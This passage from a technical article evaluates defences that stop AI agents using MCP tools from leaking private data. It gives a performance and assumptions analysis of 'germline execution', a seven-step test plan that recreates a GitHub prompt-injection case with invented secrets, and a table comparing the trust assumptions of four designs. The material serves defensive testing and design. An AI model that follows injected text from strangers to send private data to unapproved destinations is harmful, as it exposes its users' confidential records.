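| A clean copy for each destination group | 0% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the host splits the data by destination, so the split stopped the remaining leaks. Aun and colleagues wrote these attacks themselves, so the other percentages are a poor guide to real tools. The zero is better supported, because they also prove that no hidden code can leak protected data this way if their assumptions hold.

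A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, 2 to 28 times faster than restarting the tool. A call with three copies took 97 milliseconds. Four official MCP servers ran without code changes, but their typical time per call rose from 1–18 milliseconds to 39–110 milliseconds. These delays are small compared with the time a model takes to respond.

The proof against leaks rests on five assumptions:

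- A copy can communicate only through the broker. Leaks through the timing of requests don't count.
- The clean process contains no user data.
- The core of the operating system, the broker, the signature check and the label policy all work correctly.
- The tool's name, its arguments and the names of documents are public.
- A destination's reply may contain anything that the destination has clearance to receive, so the host labels the reply accordingly.

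The assumption about arguments leaves the gap that Liu found. If the model has read Ana's salary and puts it in an argument, every copy of the tool receives it. To prevent this, an operator would have to combine the copies with a system like FIDES, which can label arguments.

The method also can't copy a remote server, such as the payroll provider's, so the host falls back on the cautious label for that server's replies. In one test, this blocked three public posts by an honest remote tool, while ordinary labels blocked one. The method doesn't stop harmful actions that need no private data, such as deleting a file.

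### Trying the rules with invented secrets

Use test accounts and a distinctive invented phrase as the secret.

1. For one typical session, list the tools that read private data, those that return text from strangers, and those that can send something out. Include web searches, links in answers and the host's built-in tools, which an MCP gateway may never see. If all three lists have entries, name the rule that breaks the combination.
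2. Recreate the GitHub case with a harmless instruction and two test repositories. Note which call the software refuses, and search the public repository for the phrase.
3. Repeat the test with the private read first and the public issue second.
4. Let the model read the secret and then ask it to send the text, a summary and a translation to a destination without clearance. The software should block all three.
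5. Remove the secret's label, and then give it a label that is too low. Software can treat a missing label as the strictest one, but only a person or a separate scan is likely to notice a wrong one.
6. Give a tool the secret in one call and a harmless document in the next, and then both in a single call. Search its requests to approved destinations for the phrase, including encoded forms.
7. Run ordinary tasks as well, and count refusals and approval requests. If users have to approve too much, they will look for a way to turn the rules off.

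### What each design trusts

Tests like these can find a missing check, but every design also depends on parts that it takes on trust.

| Design | Tool | Labeller | Gateway or host | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMOS | Trusted to behave as labelled | Developer or administrator, one pair of labels per tool | Gateway, which must handle every call | Needed only for optional limits on each tool |
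| FIDES | Code and definitions trusted, data not | Whoever labels the tools' results | Host's planner and policy engine | Must keep other programs from interfering with the host |
| Liu's handles | Connecting code trusted to name the right resource and the data it accepts | Whoever labels the sources | Runtime or gateway | Doesn't contain hostile code inside the runtime |
| Germline execution | Code not trusted | Operator, for data and destinations | Broker | Must keep the copies apart |

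Only germline execution protects data from a dishonest tool. It requires trusting the operating system instead of the tool, but a company already relies on the operating system for everything else. This makes it a good choice for a tool from an unknown developer that runs on Ana's machine. If the tools are reliable and the danger comes from text written by strangers, FIDES protects against more, because it also controls which actions that text can cause.

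All four designs depend on correct labels. If somebody labels Ana's payslip as public, none of them will stop it from leaking. A company therefore gets the most protection by first labelling the few sources that would do real harm if leaked, such as payroll and medical records, and by treating everything without a label as private.
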